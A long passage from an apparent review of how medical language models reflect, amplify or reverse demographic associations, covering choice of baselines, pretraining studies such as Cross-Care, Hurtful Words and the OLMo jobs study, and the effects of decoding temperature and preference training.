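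Sometimes the statistics needed for comparison don't exist or describe the wrong country. The study of Chinese models could not check hepatitis B patients by income or health insurance, because China has no nationally representative estimates. Huang and colleagues compared several models trained mostly on Chinese data with statistics on American patients.

A more serious fault is that many prevalence figures count diagnoses, and not everyone who is ill gets one. Chen, Power and colleagues (2025), in *Correlates of missed or late versus timely diagnosis of dementia*, cite research suggesting that health services miss more than half of people with dementia. Health services also miss some groups more than others. *Associations of Individual- and Neighborhood-Level Factors with Racial and Ethnic Disparities* (2026) covers 3,429 older Americans whom a national survey had classified as having dementia,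 whether or not a doctor had diagnosed it. After adjustment for factors such as other illnesses, the odds of a timely diagnosis were 0.71 times as high for Black people, and 0.61 times as high for Hispanic people, as for White people.

Unequal diagnosis, like faulty training records, can make an accurate model look biased. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30% of people with a disease are Black, and that doctors diagnose 50% of these Black patients and 70% of the other patients. Black patients will then make up only 23% of those diagnosed. A model that gave the true share of 30% would appear to over-represent them by 7 points compared with the diagnosed patients.

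It is often unclear which way the statistics are wrong. In Britain, people from Asian ethnic groups are less likely than White people to have a dementia diagnosis. *Research on dementia and inequalities in care and support* (2026) reports that this could reflect either missed cases or less dementia. Diagnosis records alone aren't enough to tell which, because that would require testing people who never went to a doctor.

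The racial and ethnic categories are also crude. Docking and colleagues took their categories from Zack and colleagues, and acknowledge that these treat "Hispanic" as a race and leave out Native American and multiracial patients. A Black Hispanic patient has to go into one group or the other, and the model's output and the epidemiological data may classify that patient differently. Broad groups can also hide errors, since a model could match the national figure for Asian patients while describing all of them as Chinese.

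### One patient or a thousand

It isn't obvious that a model should match prevalence when it writes a single case, because one patient can't reflect the demographic proportions of everyone with the disease. A Black woman with sarcoidosis is a realistic patient, so a single case describing her isn't a mistake. The bias appears only when the model is asked for a case 1,000 times and describes nearly the same woman each time.

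Docking and colleagues suggest that models may be producing prototypical cases, in which the patient best fits the description of a disease, rather than the representative cases their test requires. Prototypes have some value in teaching, since students have to learn the usual picture before the exceptions. But if every case is a prototype, students may be slow to recognize the disease in anyone else. Leaving race out doesn't avoid the problem. Lee, Gilliland and colleagues (2022), in *Race, ethnicity, and gender representation in clinical case vignettes*, warn that mentioning race without context may reinforce biases, but that omitting it may teach students to overlook cultural differences.

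Human writers don't clearly meet the standard either. *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data* (2026) notes that sets of cases written by experts are usually small and may not reflect the variety of real patients. Researchers who build cases from real records rarely check whether the set matches the population. Even a random sample may miss rare but dangerous conditions while including many similar common ones, so a good teacher might deliberately choose cases that don't match prevalence.

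Prevalence seems a fair standard when the output must represent a population, as with the artificial patient records that Huang and colleagues studied, which developers might use to train other models. For a handful of teaching cases, variety is probably a better aim. The standard for diagnosis is harder to choose because a patient's background can be evidence of what is wrong with them. Zack and colleagues leave open how much weight a model should give it.

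### Source documents

When a model summarizes or rewrites a patient's record, the obvious baseline is the record. Researchers can use this baseline even when a company discloses little about its model, because they supply the record themselves. It also isolates the model's contribution better than prevalence does, because if the summary contains a detail about the patient that the record lacks, the model added it.

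In *Unmasking and quantifying racial bias of large language models* (2024), researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo, an earlier OpenAI model, to write medical reports that included a restatement of each patient's information. They found bias in the restatement in 16 of 200 reports. For instance, the model associated Black male patients with a safari trip in South Africa.

A model's summary should be compared with the record as written, even if the record is unfair. If a doctor unfairly called a patient "noncompliant" and the summary repeats the word, that counts as reflection. Summaries have to leave things out, so a researcher needs to decide in advance which omissions matter.

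### Clinicians' decisions

For many medical tasks the alternative to a model is a doctor, who may also be biased. Comparing the two shows whether using the model would make patients' treatment more or less equal. This comparison requires doctors' answers to the same cases, which researchers often take from older studies.

Zack and colleagues gave GPT-4 a case from an experiment in which cardiologists had rated the value of two heart tests for a patient described as either a man or a woman. The cardiologists' ratings of the stress test, which monitors the heart during exertion, did not differ significantly by the patient's sex. GPT-4 gave that test high importance for 71% of the men and 58% of the women. The cardiologists were significantly more likely to give angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries, a high rating for men. GPT-4 rated angiography as moderately important for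 every patient, with a slightly higher average score for men (5.29 out of 10, against 5.02 for women).

So GPT-4 had a clear bias on one test where the cardiologists did not, and a weaker form of their bias on the other. A study using only one of the tests would have been misleading about whether GPT-4 was more biased than the cardiologists. Even a model that matched them on both tests would still reproduce their preference for sending men to angiography.

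### Clinical guidelines

A guideline sets out what clinicians should do, so comparing a model's output with it can reveal errors that the model shares with doctors. This comparison is most useful where the right answer is the same for everyone. *Assessing Biases in Medical Decisions via Clinician and AI Chatbot Responses* (2023) used 19 cases written so that the standard of care did not depend on the patient's sex, race or social status. In one case, a chatbot suggested coronary artery disease for Black men, White men and White women, but not for Hispanic men, Black women or Hispanic women. However, the researchers kept only the chatbot's first answer to each version of a case, so some of the variation may be due to chance.

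If the baseline is a guideline that treats all groups alike, a researcher can find a disparity but can't strictly call it amplification, because the guideline contains no association for the model to strengthen.

Many decisions have no clear guideline, so the model's output has to be compared with experts' judgment instead. Zack and colleagues used teaching cases with expert lists of likely diagnoses, and tried to choose cases where the list should be the same for every patient. They concede that the experts might have written different lists for different groups.

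Guidelines can also be biased. *Adherence to Updated Race and Ethnicity Reporting Guidance in Ophthalmology Journals* (2025) notes that race-based readings of kidney and lung function have contributed to unequal care. A researcher therefore has to say which year's guideline is the baseline, because a model that still raises Black patients' estimated kidney function would match the old formula but not the race-free one.

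## What pretraining does to associations in the text

### Repeating a withdrawn formula

In the summer of 2023, Omiye, Lester and colleagues put nine questions to ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude, five times each (*Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, 2023). Physicians reviewed the answers and found debunked claims about race from every chatbot. When asked how to calculate eGFR, a measure of kidney function, both OpenAI models sometimes still recommended an adjustment for race, and some of their answers included the claim that Black people have more muscle as a justification.

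That claim can be traced to the first widely used eGFR equation, published in 1999, which included race on the grounds that Black people had more muscle on average, according to *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*. So the chatbots had learned the formula together with its original justification. *Race-Free Equations and Cardiovascular Risk Assessment* (Mensah, 2026) recounts that a consensus statement recommended race-free equations in 2021. By 2023, however, race-based equations had been in print for more than two decades.

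This looks like reflection, at least in content. Nobody outside the companies could tell whether the models also strengthened the association, because they couldn't count how often the training text used race in the formula. *Same child, different risk*, a study of how chatbots explain childhood obesity, cites the 2023 results as an example of amplification, but those results show only that the models repeated the association. Deb and Rodman (2024), in *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race*, compared models' false beliefs with people's, not with the training text, so their comparison can't settle the question either.

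The chatbots repeated some old errors more than others. All four gave false information about differences in skin thickness, but all four correctly answered that White people do not have larger brains than Black people. They gave the kidney adjustment whether or not the question mentioned race, but gave the lung adjustment only when it did. This may be because the old kidney equation included a race term, so anyone who wrote out the equation also wrote out that term. In several answers, the chatbots also made up equations for kidney or lung function, which don't reflect anything in the training text.

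Developers have since replaced all four chatbots, so these results no longer describe what patients and doctors will be told. They are still a clear case of a model repeating a specific error from medical writing. To find out whether pretraining strengthens an association, a researcher has to count how often it appears in the training text.

### Counting diseases in the Pile

*Cross-Care* (Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest medical count so far. It used the Pile, a public collection of 825 gigabytes of English text, and two model families that other researchers had trained on it, Pythia and Mamba. Two physicians drew up keywords for 89 diseases, six racial or ethnic groups and three genders. A program counted how often a disease keyword and a group keyword appeared within 250 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each other, roughly the length of a paragraph. The same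 group ranked highest with narrower windows of 50 and 100 tokens.

To test the models, the researchers wrote ten sentence templates, such as "[disease] is more common in [group] patients", and filled them with every combination of disease and group. They recorded the models' logits, the raw scores a model gives to possible words before converting them to probabilities. They averaged these over the ten templates to get one score for each combination, then used the scores to rank the groups for each disease. They could then compare the model's ranking with the ranking in the text and with real prevalence, although they found consistent American prevalence figures for only 15 of the 89 diseases.

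They compared rankings with Kendall's tau, which looks at every possible pair of groups:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A tau of 1 means that two rankings are identical, −1 that one is the other upside down, and 0 that they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on. Their figures for diabetes make a good example:

| Group | Mentions near diabetes in the Pile | Americans with diabetes per 10,000 |
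|---|---|---|
| White | 129,358 | 860 |
| Black | 73,293 | 1,310 |
| Asian | 28,723 | 1,140 |
| Hispanic | 24,370 | 1,320 |
| Indigenous | 13,062 | 2,350 |

Five groups make ten pairs. Only one pair is in the same order in both columns, with Black people ranked above Asian people. Tau is therefore (1 − 9) / 10, or −0.8, which means the order in the text is nearly the reverse of the real one.

The Pythia and Mamba rankings had almost no correlation with real prevalence, for race or for gender. They were usually closer to the rankings in the text, especially for gender, but the match was often poor. For race, the top-ranked group in the models was frequently different from the one in the text. The models ranked Hispanic patients second from last for almost every disease, while in the text Indigenous patients were second from last for 86 of the 89 diseases. The match was no better for diseases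 that the Pile mentions frequently than for those it mentions rarely.

Chen and colleagues reasonably conclude that the models lack grounding in real medical knowledge. But for race, the near-zero correlation with real prevalence can't show whether the models departed from their training text, because a perfect copy of the text would have done no better. The text's own race rankings have an average tau of about −0.05 with real prevalence, calculated from the published counts and rates. For gender, however, the text ranks the correct sex first for 11 of the 15 diseases, an average tau of 0.47, so models that scored near zero had lost information that was in the text.

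White patients rank first in the text for 87 of the 89 diseases, partly because of how mentions were counted. White Americans are the largest group, so they would get the most mentions even if writers covered all patients equally, whereas the survey's rates are adjusted for group size. The program also couldn't distinguish "White" as a race from "white" in phrases like "white blood cell". The researchers tried software that could, but it was too slow for so much text.

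Comparing one disease with another avoids part of this problem. The Pile has 80 mentions of Black people for every 100 of White people near mentions of mental illness, the highest ratio among the 15 diseases, and 56 for every 100 near mentions of chronic kidney disease. Yet in the survey, mental illness is slightly less common among Black Americans than White Americans, while chronic kidney disease is about one and a half times as common. The text therefore seems to overstate Black people's association with mental illness and understate their association with chronic kidney disease, even though "black" may not refer to race in some of these passages.

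### What a ranking can't show

*Cross-Care* compares rankings, so it can show whether a model reversed an association in the text, but not whether pretraining strengthened the associations that the models did learn. If men made up 51% of a disease's mentions in the text and the model favored men 99 to 1, both rankings would put men first.

It is also unclear how much the rankings depend on the disease. A model may assign a higher probability to "White patients" than to "Pacific Islander patients" in any sentence, and the averaged scores don't correct for this. In an extreme case from the same study, Mistral-7B, a French company's general model, ranked men first for all 89 diseases when the templates were in French and women first for all 89 when they were in Chinese. Its tau for gender in French was 0.20, which is the score any model would get by always ranking men first, because nine of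 the 15 diseases with prevalence figures are more common in men.

The most surprising result is that the larger the Pythia or Mamba model, the less its choice of top gender followed the text. The larger models' rankings were no closer to real prevalence, as they should have been if these models were better at telling a claim about prevalence from two words that merely appear in the same paragraph. The models may instead differ in their general preferences for certain phrases. The largest had 12 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), which is small by current standards, so the trend can't safely be extended to the models of 2026.

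### Before and after reading hospital notes

An older study, *Hurtful Words* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2020), adjusted for general preferences and was better designed to isolate the effect of pretraining. The researchers tested SciBERT, an existing fill-in-the-blank model trained on scientific papers, before and after training it further on the MIMIC notes.

Their test sentences were written like the notes, as in "this is a 45 yo [blank] with a hx of schizophrenia" ("hx" means history). The researchers divided the probability the model gave to a male or female word in the blank by the probability it gave when the sentence did not name the condition. The score is the logarithm of this ratio. If a model gives male words a higher probability in every sentence, the division should cancel that out. The table shows the male score minus the female score, so a positive number means that naming the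 condition shifted the model's predictions towards male words. The second column is men's share of the patients whose discharge notes mention the condition.

| Condition | Men in the notes | Gap before training on notes | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | 64.6% | −0.19 | 1.86 |
| Heart disease | 58.7% | −0.13 | 0.62 |
| Addiction | 57.4% | −0.11 | 0.54 |
| Painkillers | 56.9% | −0.83 | −0.18 |
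| Diabetes | 56.3% | −0.15 | 1.07 |
| Hypertension | 55.8% | −0.02 | 0.84 |
| "Do not resuscitate" order | 51.9% | 0.04 | 0.72 |
| Mental illness | 48.4% | −0.25 | 0.35 |

Before the extra training, the difference between male and female scores was statistically significant for two of the eight topics. Afterwards it was significant for every topic except painkillers, and in all seven it leaned towards men. Zhang and colleagues describe this as the model picking up the gender majority in the notes.

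By a rough calculation, the model amplified the link between men and HIV, and produced a link between men and hypertension that the notes barely contain, if at all. About 56% of the patients the researchers drew from the same hospital were men, and the share for hypertension is the same, so hypertension has no particular link to either sex. But if the scores are natural logarithms, its gap of 0.84 means that naming hypertension multiplied the model's odds of a male word over a female one by 2.3. For HIV, the share of men in the notes corresponds to odds about 1.4 times those for patients in general, while the model multiplied the odds by 6.4.

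For mental illness, by contrast, pretraining on the notes gave SciBERT the opposite association to the one in the text. Women were a slight majority of the patients with mental illness in the notes, and a much larger share than among the hospital's patients overall. SciBERT associated mental illness more with women before this training and more with men afterwards.

These multiples are uncertain because the 56% comes from a slightly different set of patients than the shares in the table, and each score averages over hundreds or thousands of phrasings. The nearly uniform lean towards men also suggests that the division didn't fully remove the model's general preference. If so, some of the apparent exaggeration in the link between men and HIV or hypertension comes from a general tendency to predict that patients are male. Even so, the before-and-after design makes it fairly clear that training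 on the notes caused the change.

SciBERT showed racial bias before it was trained on any hospital notes. Zhang and colleagues gave it a sentence about a patient who "became belligerent and violent" and had it fill in where the patient was sent. It filled in the hospital for a White patient and prison for a Black patient. This is one striking example, not a measurement, and nobody counted such sentences in the scientific papers it was trained on.

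The researchers also used the trained model to predict deaths and diagnoses in 57 tasks. The share of real cases it caught differed significantly between men and women in 13 tasks, and the model did better for men in eight of those. There were seven significant differences between Hispanic patients and other groups, all to the disadvantage of Hispanic patients. These disparities in accuracy could come from unequal amounts of data, messier records or patients with more complicated illnesses, and Zhang and colleagues did not try to separate the causes.

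*Gender bias in (non)-contextual clinical word embeddings for stereotypical medical categories* (Sogancioglu, Mijsters and colleagues, 2022) compares two tools that represent clinical words as lists of numbers, though few developers would now build a medical assistant on either. BioWordVec gives each word one fixed list, while clinical-BERT adjusts the list to the surrounding sentence. Both linked gender to mental disorders, sexually transmitted diseases and personality traits, and the links were stronger in BioWordVec. Some of the links conflicted with the medical literature, but that doesn't settle whether they were already in the training text or training introduced them.

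### The ClinicalBERT audit

In the newest study of this kind, *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (June 2026), Kehinde Soetan argues that ClinicalBERT's biases come mostly from the model and not from the MIMIC notes it was trained on. If that were right, cleaning up the notes would do little to reduce the biases.

Soetan took 98 sentences from the notes and inserted a description of the patient, such as "Black female" or "Asian male". The model then gave a probability for a hidden word, such as "agitated", "refused" or "requested". White men were the reference group. For each word whose probability differed significantly, Soetan looked up how often the word appeared in the notes of patients of that race and of White patients, and compared two signs:

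- **Model:** is the word more likely (+) or less likely (−) for this group than for White men?
- **Text:** is the word more frequent (+) or less frequent (−) in this group's notes than in White patients' notes?

A finding counted as reflection if the signs matched and as a contradiction if they were opposite. Of 32 significant findings, 21 were contradictions, including 12 of the 15 for Black patients. For example, "refused" appeared about twice as often in Black patients' notes as in White patients', but the model gave it a lower probability for Black women than for White men.

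Soetan calls these contradictions amplification, but they are reversals. The method can't detect amplification in the usual sense. If "refused" were slightly more frequent in Black patients' notes and the model made it ten times as likely, the signs would match and the result would count as reflection.

A more basic problem with the baseline is that Soetan sorted the notes by the race in each patient's hospital record, which the model never saw. The model could learn a link between "Black" and "refused" only from passages that contain both. If a nurse writes "pt refused meds" about a Black patient without mentioning race, the word counts towards the Black patients' total but teaches the model nothing about Black patients. A fairer baseline would be how often "refused" appears in similar sentences that state the patient's race. Soetan acknowledges that the word frequencies ignore context and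 that the inserted descriptions may be rare in real notes.

The counts also appear to be very small. The rates per 10,000 words are all multiples of 4.17 for Hispanic patients and of 4.76 for Asian patients. This would happen if the baseline contained only about 2,400 words of notes on Hispanic patients and 2,100 on Asian patients, with no word appearing more than ten times. The other rates fit totals of about 13,000 words for Black patients and 89,000 for White patients. MIMIC contains some two million notes, so the baseline would be only a small sample of it.

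With so few words, the sign of a difference can flip by chance. "Agitated" has a rate of 4.62 for Black patients and 4.38 for White patients, and on this reading it appeared six times in the Black patients' notes. One fewer appearance would have turned two contradictions into reflections. For Asian patients, "agitated" and "requested" have rates of zero, but one would expect each to appear only about once in 2,100 words. The published figures also conflict for one word, "compliance", which is more frequent for Black patients in the main table and for White patients in the appendix.

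The results also don't add up to 32. The tables list 17 significant findings, and the paper gives the same total elsewhere. Based on the published word rates, 13 of these are contradictions and three are reflections. The last concerns White women and can't be scored because the rates aren't split by sex. The share of contradictions is therefore higher among the listed findings than in the headline figure, but seven of the 13 depend on a zero or on a difference of about one appearance. Soetan reports that all 17 remained significant after a standard correction for running many tests. However, two of them have p-values of 0.050, which could pass that correction only if every test in the batch was significant. This suggests that the batch left out the nonsignificant tests.

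ClinicalBERT's predictions do change when only the patient's race and sex change, most clearly for "requested" and "agreed", to which it assigns lower probabilities for Black patients than for White men. For "requested" and "refused", the differences go in the opposite direction from the word counts, which are small but not negligible. The higher rate of "refused" in Black patients' notes also fits what Sun and colleagues found in Chicago. The model may therefore reverse these associations, and counting the words in all MIMIC sentences that mention race could test this. The evidence doesn't support the broader claim that most of the model's bias arose in training.

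### OLMo and a fully public text

The best-documented comparison of a text generator with its training data is about jobs rather than diseases. Thaler and colleagues studied the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo and its training data, Dolma, a public collection of three trillion tokens. They retrieved up to 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations and counted male and female words in the sentences that named the occupation. They then had OLMo continue openings such as "On a typical day, the [occupation]" and checked the gendered words in its continuations. They collected over three million passages from the pretrained model and two post-trained versions.

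The stereotype score for an occupation is the absolute difference between men's share and 50%, so a job that is 75% male or 75% female scores 0.25. The average score was 0.25 in the text and 0.35 in the pretrained model's output, which means the typical split went from about 75/25 to about 85/15. Women's share fell by 8.5 percentage points on average.

This is the strongest sign of amplification in any of these studies, but not every stereotype grew. The model moved almost every kind of job towards men, which amplified the association where men were already the majority and weakened it where women were. Construction jobs leaned towards men in the text, and their score rose from 0.37 to 0.43. Personal care jobs leaned towards women, and their score fell from 0.08 to 0.02 as women's share dropped. *Hurtful Words* found a similar lean towards men.

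Healthcare practitioners, a sector that includes doctors, nurses and pharmacists, had one of the larger shifts. Their score rose from 0.09 to 0.20, and women's share fell by almost 13 points. The counting method may explain some of this, because a sentence like "the doctor examined her" adds a female word to the count for doctors without indicating the doctor's gender. Medical sentences often mention patients, so the text may make these jobs look more gender-balanced than their workforce is. OLMo's passages were about the worker, so they probably contained fewer gendered words about other people.

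Another difference in method could inflate the result. The researchers discarded any generated passage that contained both male and female words. Suppose 75% of gendered words are male, in both the text and the output, and each passage contains two of them, chosen independently. Then 56% of passages have two male words, 6% have two female words, and the rest are mixed. Without the mixed passages, 90% are male, although the model has added no bias. In real writing, the gendered words in a passage usually refer to the same person, so the effect would be much smaller. But it would still raise the male share, and a rise from 75% to 85% is small enough for it to matter.

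The prompts also differed from the text because they described a nameless worker, while many sentences in Dolma are about particular people. A model can look biased because the researcher compared its output with the wrong part of the training data, as happened with the image captions that Seshadri and colleagues studied. A fairer test would give OLMo the openings of real sentences from Dolma and count gendered words the same way in its continuations and in the originals. Until someone does this, the rise from 0.25 to 0.35 is better read as an upper estimate of what pretraining added.

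The paper has firmer evidence for its other main result, which is that occupations with more women in the text also had more women in the pretrained model's output. This held across all the prompts and settings the researchers tried. The differences between occupations came from the data, even if the overall shift towards men did not.

### Why a model might exaggerate

In the ideal case, a model's loss is lowest when its probabilities match the proportions in the text, so any amplification in pretraining needs an explanation. Theories of amplification mostly come from work on classifiers, which choose between labels, and apply only partly to language models.

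Models may amplify bias because they give too much weight to weak clues. Suppose a case description contains three details, each of which makes the patient 1.5 times as likely to be a woman as a man. If the details always appear together, they count as one piece of evidence, and the right probability is 60%. A model that counts them separately multiplies the three odds to get 3.4 to 1, or a probability of 77%. With more examples, it would learn that the clues overlap. Leino and colleagues found that this kind of error comes from having too few training examples, which suggests that it should be worst for rare diseases. *Cross-Care* provides weak evidence against this. The models' rankings matched the text about as well for rarely mentioned diseases as for common ones, but comparing rankings would miss an exaggeration that left the order unchanged.

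Another explanation is that a small model can't store a separate sex ratio for every disease, so it may use an average. If one disease is 60% female in the text and another is 90% female, a model that uses 75% for both amplifies the first association and attenuates the second by the same amount. This could explain why the association for mental illness flipped in *Hurtful Words*: most of the conditions in the notes had a male majority, and the model may have applied that pattern to the exception. Averaging explains OLMo less well, because it should have weakened the association between men and the most male-dominated jobs, but the association for construction grew stronger.

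If capacity were the main cause, larger models should follow their training text more closely. Ali, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested something close to this outside medicine in *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models*. They trained BERT, a fill-in-the-blank model, in four sizes from 11 to 110 million parameters. One set of models learned from Wikipedia, one from a large web scrape, and one from a mixture. Within each set, the models saw the same passages in the same order and differed only in size.

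Larger models trained on Wikipedia linked jobs to a gender slightly more strongly. In models trained on the web scrape, these links seemed to weaken with size, and the mixture produced no clear trend. Wikipedia contained more male pronouns near some jobs, notably "professor" and "teacher". Larger models also generally described groups such as Muslims or elderly people in more negative words. This negativity was highest in models trained on the web scrape, which was also the more negative text. Ali and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at picking up such features of their data.

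That would mean the larger models reflected the bias in their text more faithfully rather than exaggerating it more. But the researchers measured bias on different scales in the text and in the models, so they couldn't tell whether any model was more biased than its training text. Their models were also small and only briefly trained. In *Cross-Care*, the larger models followed the text less closely, so the two studies together don't establish a reliable rule about the effect of model size.

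Hall and colleagues' image experiments suggest a last explanation, which is that a patient's demographic group is often easier to detect than the disease. A model that can't interpret a patient's test results will rely on the patient's sex instead.

A language model can rely on a patient's sex, though, without exaggerating the association. In the worked example with 2,000 patients, a model given only each patient's sex could match the rates in the records exactly by assigning every woman a 9% risk and every man a 1% risk. The exaggeration begins when something turns these probabilities into a single answer.

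## How post-training and decoding change the association

The decoding rule, which picks words from a model's probabilities, can exaggerate an association that the model learned at exactly the right strength.

Developers also change the probabilities themselves before anyone uses the model. They usually begin post-training by teaching the model to imitate good replies to example requests. In preference training, people or other models then choose the better of two replies, and developers train the model to favor replies like the chosen ones. Developers of medical models may also pretrain a general model further on medical text. Decoding comes last, but its arithmetic is the simplest and explains much of what preference training does.

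### From probabilities to words

Suppose the training text describes 60% of sarcoidosis patients as Black and 40% as White, and a model has learned those proportions perfectly. If the decoding rule picks words at random according to the model's probabilities, 60% of the invented patients will be Black. Most systems also have a setting called temperature. It raises each probability to the power 1/t, where t is the temperature, and then divides by the total so that the results add up to 1:

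p′(i) = p(i)^(1/t) / Σ p(j)^(1/t)

At a temperature of 0.5, the power is 2. Squaring gives 0.36 for "Black" and 0.16 for "White", and 0.36 / 0.52 is 69%. Other temperatures give other results:

| Decoding rule | Black patients in output | Compared with the text |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | 55% | Attenuation |
| Temperature 1 | 60% | Reflection |
| Temperature 0.7 | 64% | Amplification |
| Temperature 0.5 | 69% | Amplification |
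| Temperature 0.2 | 88% | Amplification |
| Always the likeliest word | 100% | Amplification |

The model's own probabilities are the same in every row, so the output alone can't show how strong an association the model learned.

Decoding can even reverse an association if writers use several words for one group. Suppose a model gives "man" a probability of 40%, "woman" 35% and "lady" 25%. Women are 60% of the patients, but a rule that always picks the most likely word produces only men.

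The OLMo study of jobs and gender seems to contradict this. Thaler and colleagues tried four decoding rules: a temperature of 1, a temperature of 0.7, sampling from the 40 most likely words, and sampling from the smallest set of words that together have 90% of the probability. The decoding rule and the type of prompt explained less than 3% of the variation in women's share of the output.

But these rules have mild effects. The 40-word limit leaves the ratio of "he" to "she" unchanged as long as both are on the list, and the 90% rule removes "she" only when "he" is already much more likely. If a single word decided the gender, a temperature of 0.7 would raise a 75% male share to 83%. The researchers did not test always picking the likeliest word, which has the largest effect.

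A decoding rule can also shift the results noticeably while explaining little of the variation, because most of the variation is between jobs. If women's share had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points and one of the four decoding rules moved it by 6 points, the choice of rule would explain only about 3% of the variation. The OLMo result shows that the choice among these four rules mattered much less than the choice of job, but not that decoding is harmless.

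### How raters' preferences narrow the output

Preference training rewards a model for replies that raters like and penalizes it for moving too far from its starting point. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out where this leads when there are two possible replies. If a share p of raters prefers a reply, its final probability is proportional to:

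(starting probability) × p^(1/β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty, which developers usually set between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, the formula raises the raters' shares to the tenth power. If the model starts with no preference and 80% of raters favor one reply, the model ends up giving that reply 99.9999% of the time.

Much weaker preferences could also change the patients a model invents. Suppose a model initially makes 60% of sarcoidosis patients Black, and 55% of raters prefer the version of a case with a Black patient. With β at 0.1, the share of Black patients rises to 92%. If 55% of raters prefer the White patient instead, the share falls to 17%, which reverses the association. If raters are evenly split, the share stays at 60%.

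These figures describe the result of perfect training, which real training may not reach. But Slocum and colleagues also saw outputs narrow in practice. They trained a small general model on a standard set of preferences and asked it for 100 two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close family member. The doctor often had the same name and gender across stories. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made the stories more varied but also produced strings of non-words.

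This can happen even if raters have no views about race or sex, as long as they like familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this preference typicality bias in *Verbalized Sampling*. They took 6,874 pairs of replies that raters had judged equally correct and used two pretrained models to measure how predictable each reply was. Raters tended to find the more predictable reply more helpful.

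The researchers then added this liking to the usual formula for preference training. For replies that are equally good in other respects, the final probability is proportional to:

(starting probability)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

The weight α measures how much raters like predictable text. The formula is the same as the one for temperature, with a temperature of 1/γ. If α and β are equal, γ is 2, and the model's own probability for a Black patient rises from 60% to 69%, so setting the temperature to 1 no longer restores the original proportions.

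*Verbalized Sampling* estimates α at 0.57 with one pretrained model and 0.65 with the other. Those numbers shouldn't be used directly in the formula, because the paper estimates them from the average predictability per word, while the formula uses the probability of the whole reply. In a long case description, changing "White" to "Black" hardly affects the average. Predictable replies may also be clearer or better organized, which raters could reasonably reward. The evidence for typicality bias is therefore good, but it doesn't establish how much the bias affects the race or sex of the patients a model describes.

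### Which stage does the narrowing?

Researchers disagree about whether the loss of variety comes mainly from training on example answers or from preference training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), a study of repeated names in stories, cites work that attributes the loss to preference training and finds that training on example answers preserves variety.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), Karouzos, Tan and Aletras found that the variety lost at each training stage differed between versions of Olmo 3, a later generation of OLMo whose developers released copies of the model after each stage. They generated 16 replies to each prompt, across 15 kinds of task, and measured how much the replies differed in meaning. The Think version, which learned from reasoning examples written by two other models, lost 62% of the pretrained model's variety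 while learning from those examples and only 4% in preference training. The Instruct version, which learned from a wider range of examples, lost 38% and 23% at the same two stages.

Instruct's developers started from the already narrowed version of Think, so Instruct's broader training examples restored some of the lost variety. The content of the examples therefore seems to matter as much as the training method. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) supports this with small models trained on an artificial language with known probabilities. Most of the models produced less varied text than the language, but some that learned from very few examples produced more varied text.

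Replies can look varied even when their content isn't. Among 16 stories written by Olmo 3, post-training reduced the effective number of different stories from 6.9 to about 2.6, while the Think version's vocabulary became more varied. Similarly, a set of invented patients could nearly all be Black women even if their names, jobs and hometowns differed.

None of this work measured associations between patients and diseases. Narrowing a model's answers to one kind of patient amplifies an association only if the training text already leaned toward that kind of patient. The preferred answer also may not reflect a bias about the group. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that nearly all the models tested settled on the same option in several questions about social identity, but most of them also favored the option labeled C regardless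 of its content.

### When a correction overshoots

Post-training can also push a model away from a stereotype, sometimes too far. The OLMo study shows this most clearly because Thaler and colleagues could compare the post-trained versions with both the pretrained model and its training text. As before, the stereotype score measures distance from an even split. Changes in women's share are in percentage points relative to the training text.

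| | Training text | Pretrained model | After example answers | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotype score, all jobs | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Change in women's share, all jobs | – | −8.5 | +10.5 | +27.1 |
| Stereotype score, healthcare practitioners | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Change in women's share, healthcare practitioners | – | −12.6 | +19.1 | +37.0 |

Training on example answers lowered the overall score for jobs, and preference training raised it back to the level of the training text. But by then the model over-represented women in most occupations, so the matching score did not mean that it reflected the text.

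For doctors, nurses and other healthcare practitioners, the score barely changed when the model was trained on example answers, going from 0.20 to 0.22, but women's share rose by almost 32 points, taking them from underrepresented to overrepresented relative to the text. By a rough calculation, women made up about 44% of these workers in the text, 31% in the pretrained model's output, 63% after training on example answers and 81% after preference training.

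Some of this change may come from the prompts. The researchers gave the pretrained model unfinished sentences, such as "The nurse works", but asked the two post-trained versions to describe a person who does the job. A fair comparison would use the same prompts for all three. The difference between the two post-trained versions is more reliable because both got the same prompts.

It is less clear why women's share rose so much. In the example answers, 39% of the gendered words near job names were female, so the model didn't simply copy the overall proportions. It may have learned from the answers most like those the researchers asked for, such as personal profiles, where women could have been more common.

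Preference training can overshoot for a more obvious reason, because it trains a model on the difference between preferred and rejected replies. In OLMo's preference data, both leaned male, with an average imbalance of 12.8% in the preferred replies and 20.4% in the rejected ones. A model that learns to move away from the rejected replies can pass an even split and lean female, just as a 55% preference among raters can become a 92% share of the output.

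Other models show a similar pattern. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked each of ten models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to begin 75 stories about people in each of 106 occupations. They inferred the main character's gender from the name. Women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, and men did in only five.

Yet the models still ranked the occupations in a stereotyped order. In all ten models, the order from most female to most male matched people's ratings of how masculine each job seemed more closely than it matched US labor statistics. A general shift towards women can leave the order unchanged. Suppose women are initially 80% of a model's nurses and 20% of its surgeons, and post-training multiplies the odds of a woman by six in both jobs. Women become 96% of nurses and 60% of surgeons. The association between nursing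 and women has grown stronger, and the one between surgery and men has reversed, but nurses are still more likely than surgeons to be women.

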